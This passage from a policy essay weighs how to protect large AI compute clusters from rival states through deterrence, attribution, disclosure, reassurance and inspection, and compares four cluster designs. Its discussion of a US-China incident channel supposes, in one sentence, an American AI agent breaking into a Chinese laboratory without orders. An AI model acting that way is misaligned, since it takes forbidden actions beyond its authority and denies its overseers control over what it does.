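Smaller attacks are harder to deter. Damaging the attacker's AI industry in return may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might accept the loss of a modest cluster to destroy the leader's best one. The defender would have to threaten something else the attacker values, which raises the risk of war and makes the threat harder to believe. A public red line can make the threat more credible, but an adversary can then operate safely just short of it. Building near a city would also strengthen deterrence, because an attack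 that killed many people would be more likely to bring retaliation. But a city seems unlikely to agree to this, and MAIM's supporters recommend remote sites so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to bring retaliation.

The threat of retaliation is weakest against an attacker that can hide. In the earlier model, delaying a rival's project by six months was worth about 0.01 units to the attacker. Suppose the victim has a one-in-five chance of proving who did it, and would then retaliate half the time. The attacker would be punished only one time in ten, so the punishment would have to exceed 0.1 units to deter it, which was the assumed loss from a conventional war. A president's threat to do that much harm over a damaged transformer would hardly be credible. If investigators could identify the culprit four times in five, a quarter of that punishment would be enough. Better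 attribution is therefore well worth funding, and it threatens only those planning an attack.

Openness also makes deterrence easier, because a government cannot easily warn others away from a cluster whose existence it denies. A rival might even hope that the owner of a secret site would hide the damage from an attack, as Syria did when it bulldozed al-Kibar.

Builders also have to choose whether to reveal or conceal their defences. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long studied how states make this choice about secret military capabilities in peacetime. Revealing a capability may impress a rival, but it also gives the rival a chance to prepare a countermeasure. Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has others that do the same job, or if it doubts that the rival can counter it effectively.

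By this reasoning, a builder could safely announce that it had spare clusters, as long as it kept some of their locations secret. It should keep quiet about a trap for hackers, who would avoid it once they knew how it worked. Whether to reveal a breakthrough in AI is harder to decide, because doing so might deter an attack or might convince the rival that it is running out of time.

### Reassuring rivals

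Reassuring rivals gives them more reason to leave the cluster alone. It may cost little money, but the builder usually has to give up some of its secrecy, control or lead.

Declaring a peaceful purpose is the easiest way to reassure foreign governments, and probably the weakest. Mueller expects them to trust actions over words and to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. He advises the leading country to avoid overselling AGI as a weapon, but admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

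A builder could support its declarations by keeping military and civilian work visibly apart. Vaynman and Volpe, in the same collection, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to do this, such as running military systems on distinct hardware. If a country put its military work in separate, declared halls, rivals could worry less about the other halls. But the military halls would become obvious targets in a war, and rivals would still want to check that the rest of the site was civilian.

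Sharing the cluster's benefits gives a rival something to lose. Mueller thinks rewards work best if they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Guaranteed access to an American company's best models would work this way, since Chinese users would lose it if their government attacked the cluster. But the access would also speed up Chinese AI work, and Beijing would be unwise to rely on something Washington could cut off at any time.

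Joint ownership would be harder to reverse. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together, and their company, Urenco, still operates. But sharing can also spread secrets. A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them for its plant at Kahuta.

Urenco's owners were allies, but the United States and China are rivals, and whichever country hosted their joint cluster could seize it. Mueller suggests that even a group of countries without China might reassure Beijing to some extent, if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain the United States.

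### Why inspection is hard to agree on

Inspection can be more convincing than a promise, but Coe and Vaynman show that it must reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information to attack or arm itself.

A simplified version of their model shows why the first condition is difficult for AI. Suppose a builder has agreed to limits and is considering a secret project that breaks them. The model uses five quantities:

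- λ is the chance that the project succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that inspectors detect the project if it has not yet succeeded.
- k is what the attempt costs the builder.
- G is how much more success is worth to the builder than getting caught.
- S is the builder's reward for keeping the agreement. It loses this if inspectors catch it, or if the project succeeds and so becomes known.

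Ignoring the small discount for future benefits, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The faster a builder's secret project could succeed, the more likely inspectors must be to detect it. With S = 1, G = 10 and k = 0.1, inspectors need at least a 37% chance of detecting a project that has a 5% chance of success in each period. If the project's chance of success is 10%, they need at least an 89% chance of detecting it.

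A new cluster takes years to build, so satellites might be enough to enforce a limit on new sites. The first US-Soviet agreement to limit strategic missiles relied on satellites to count missile silos. A limit on training would need inspectors or instruments inside existing sites almost continuously, because owners can easily change what their chips are doing.

Coe and Vaynman's second condition is hard to meet because inspectors in a large cluster could learn its secrets and weak points as well as its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the idea of an IAEA for AI. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's other military strengths, but the same AI may be used throughout its economy and armed forces.

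Refusing inspection can be dangerous too. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his personal security office. It feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the war in 2003. An AI company that kept Chinese inspectors away from its algorithms could raise the same suspicion even if it had broken no rule.

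The 1987 treaty that abolished land-based intermediate-range missiles is a more encouraging precedent. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites, and the final agreement allowed narrower ones. American negotiators also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles.

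The verification hardware that Brundage hopes for would do a similar job in a cluster, but both governments would have to trust it. Until they do, they will find it much easier to agree on inspections of a site's size than on inspections of the computations it runs.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

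The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), that agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has publicly promised to leave the other's data centres alone, and these accounts do not indicate that the leaders discussed attacks on AI infrastructure.

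The incident channel could still prevent some misunderstandings. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese laboratory without orders, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. It notes that in July over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

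Mazarr proposes a non-attack pledge in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that would cover clusters directly. He accepts that such pledges would not remove all suspicion. Covert sabotage would be the easiest way to break one, so the pledge, like a threat of retaliation, would depend on better attribution.

### Four designs compared

| Design | What rivals can see | How it looks to them | What one successful attack could stop | Main cost to the builder |
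|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open national project | The site, its size and its declared aim | A bid for dominance, unless inspection or shared access suggests otherwise | Most of the project | An exposed site, and lost secrets if inspectors enter |
| Secret national project | Little, until they discover it | A bid for dominance that the builder tried to hide | Most of the project | Long delays, and more suspicion after discovery |
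| Dispersed commercial sites | The sites and their size, but not who is using which chips | Mostly ordinary business | A small part of the work | Slower links and many sites to guard |
| Jointly owned site | The site and, for its partners, the work inside | Fairly safe to partners, perhaps threatening to others | Most of the shared project | Shared secrets and control |

Dispersed commercial sites look safest for the next few years. Companies have already built many of them, and their customers give a rival some reason to believe they are ordinary businesses. The rival still could not rule out a secret project at one of them, so a serious scare might lead it to suspect the whole industry. A government that wanted the tightest security would also struggle to control so many privately owned sites.

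A jointly owned site would do more to remove the motive for attack, because a partner that bombed it would destroy its own property. But the United States and China would need considerable trust to build one, and with that much trust, the race between them would already be less dangerous. They could start with a small cluster for AI safety research, which would put fewer secrets at risk and show whether the arrangement worked.

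The risk from an open national project depends heavily on how the builder behaves. Rivals could find a desert compound fairly reassuring if it had foreign customers and inspectors, but frightening if the country's president promised permanent dominance. Secrecy is a poor choice for a project this large, because rivals would probably find the site during construction, when it would be easiest to destroy and the builder would have the least evidence that it was harmless.
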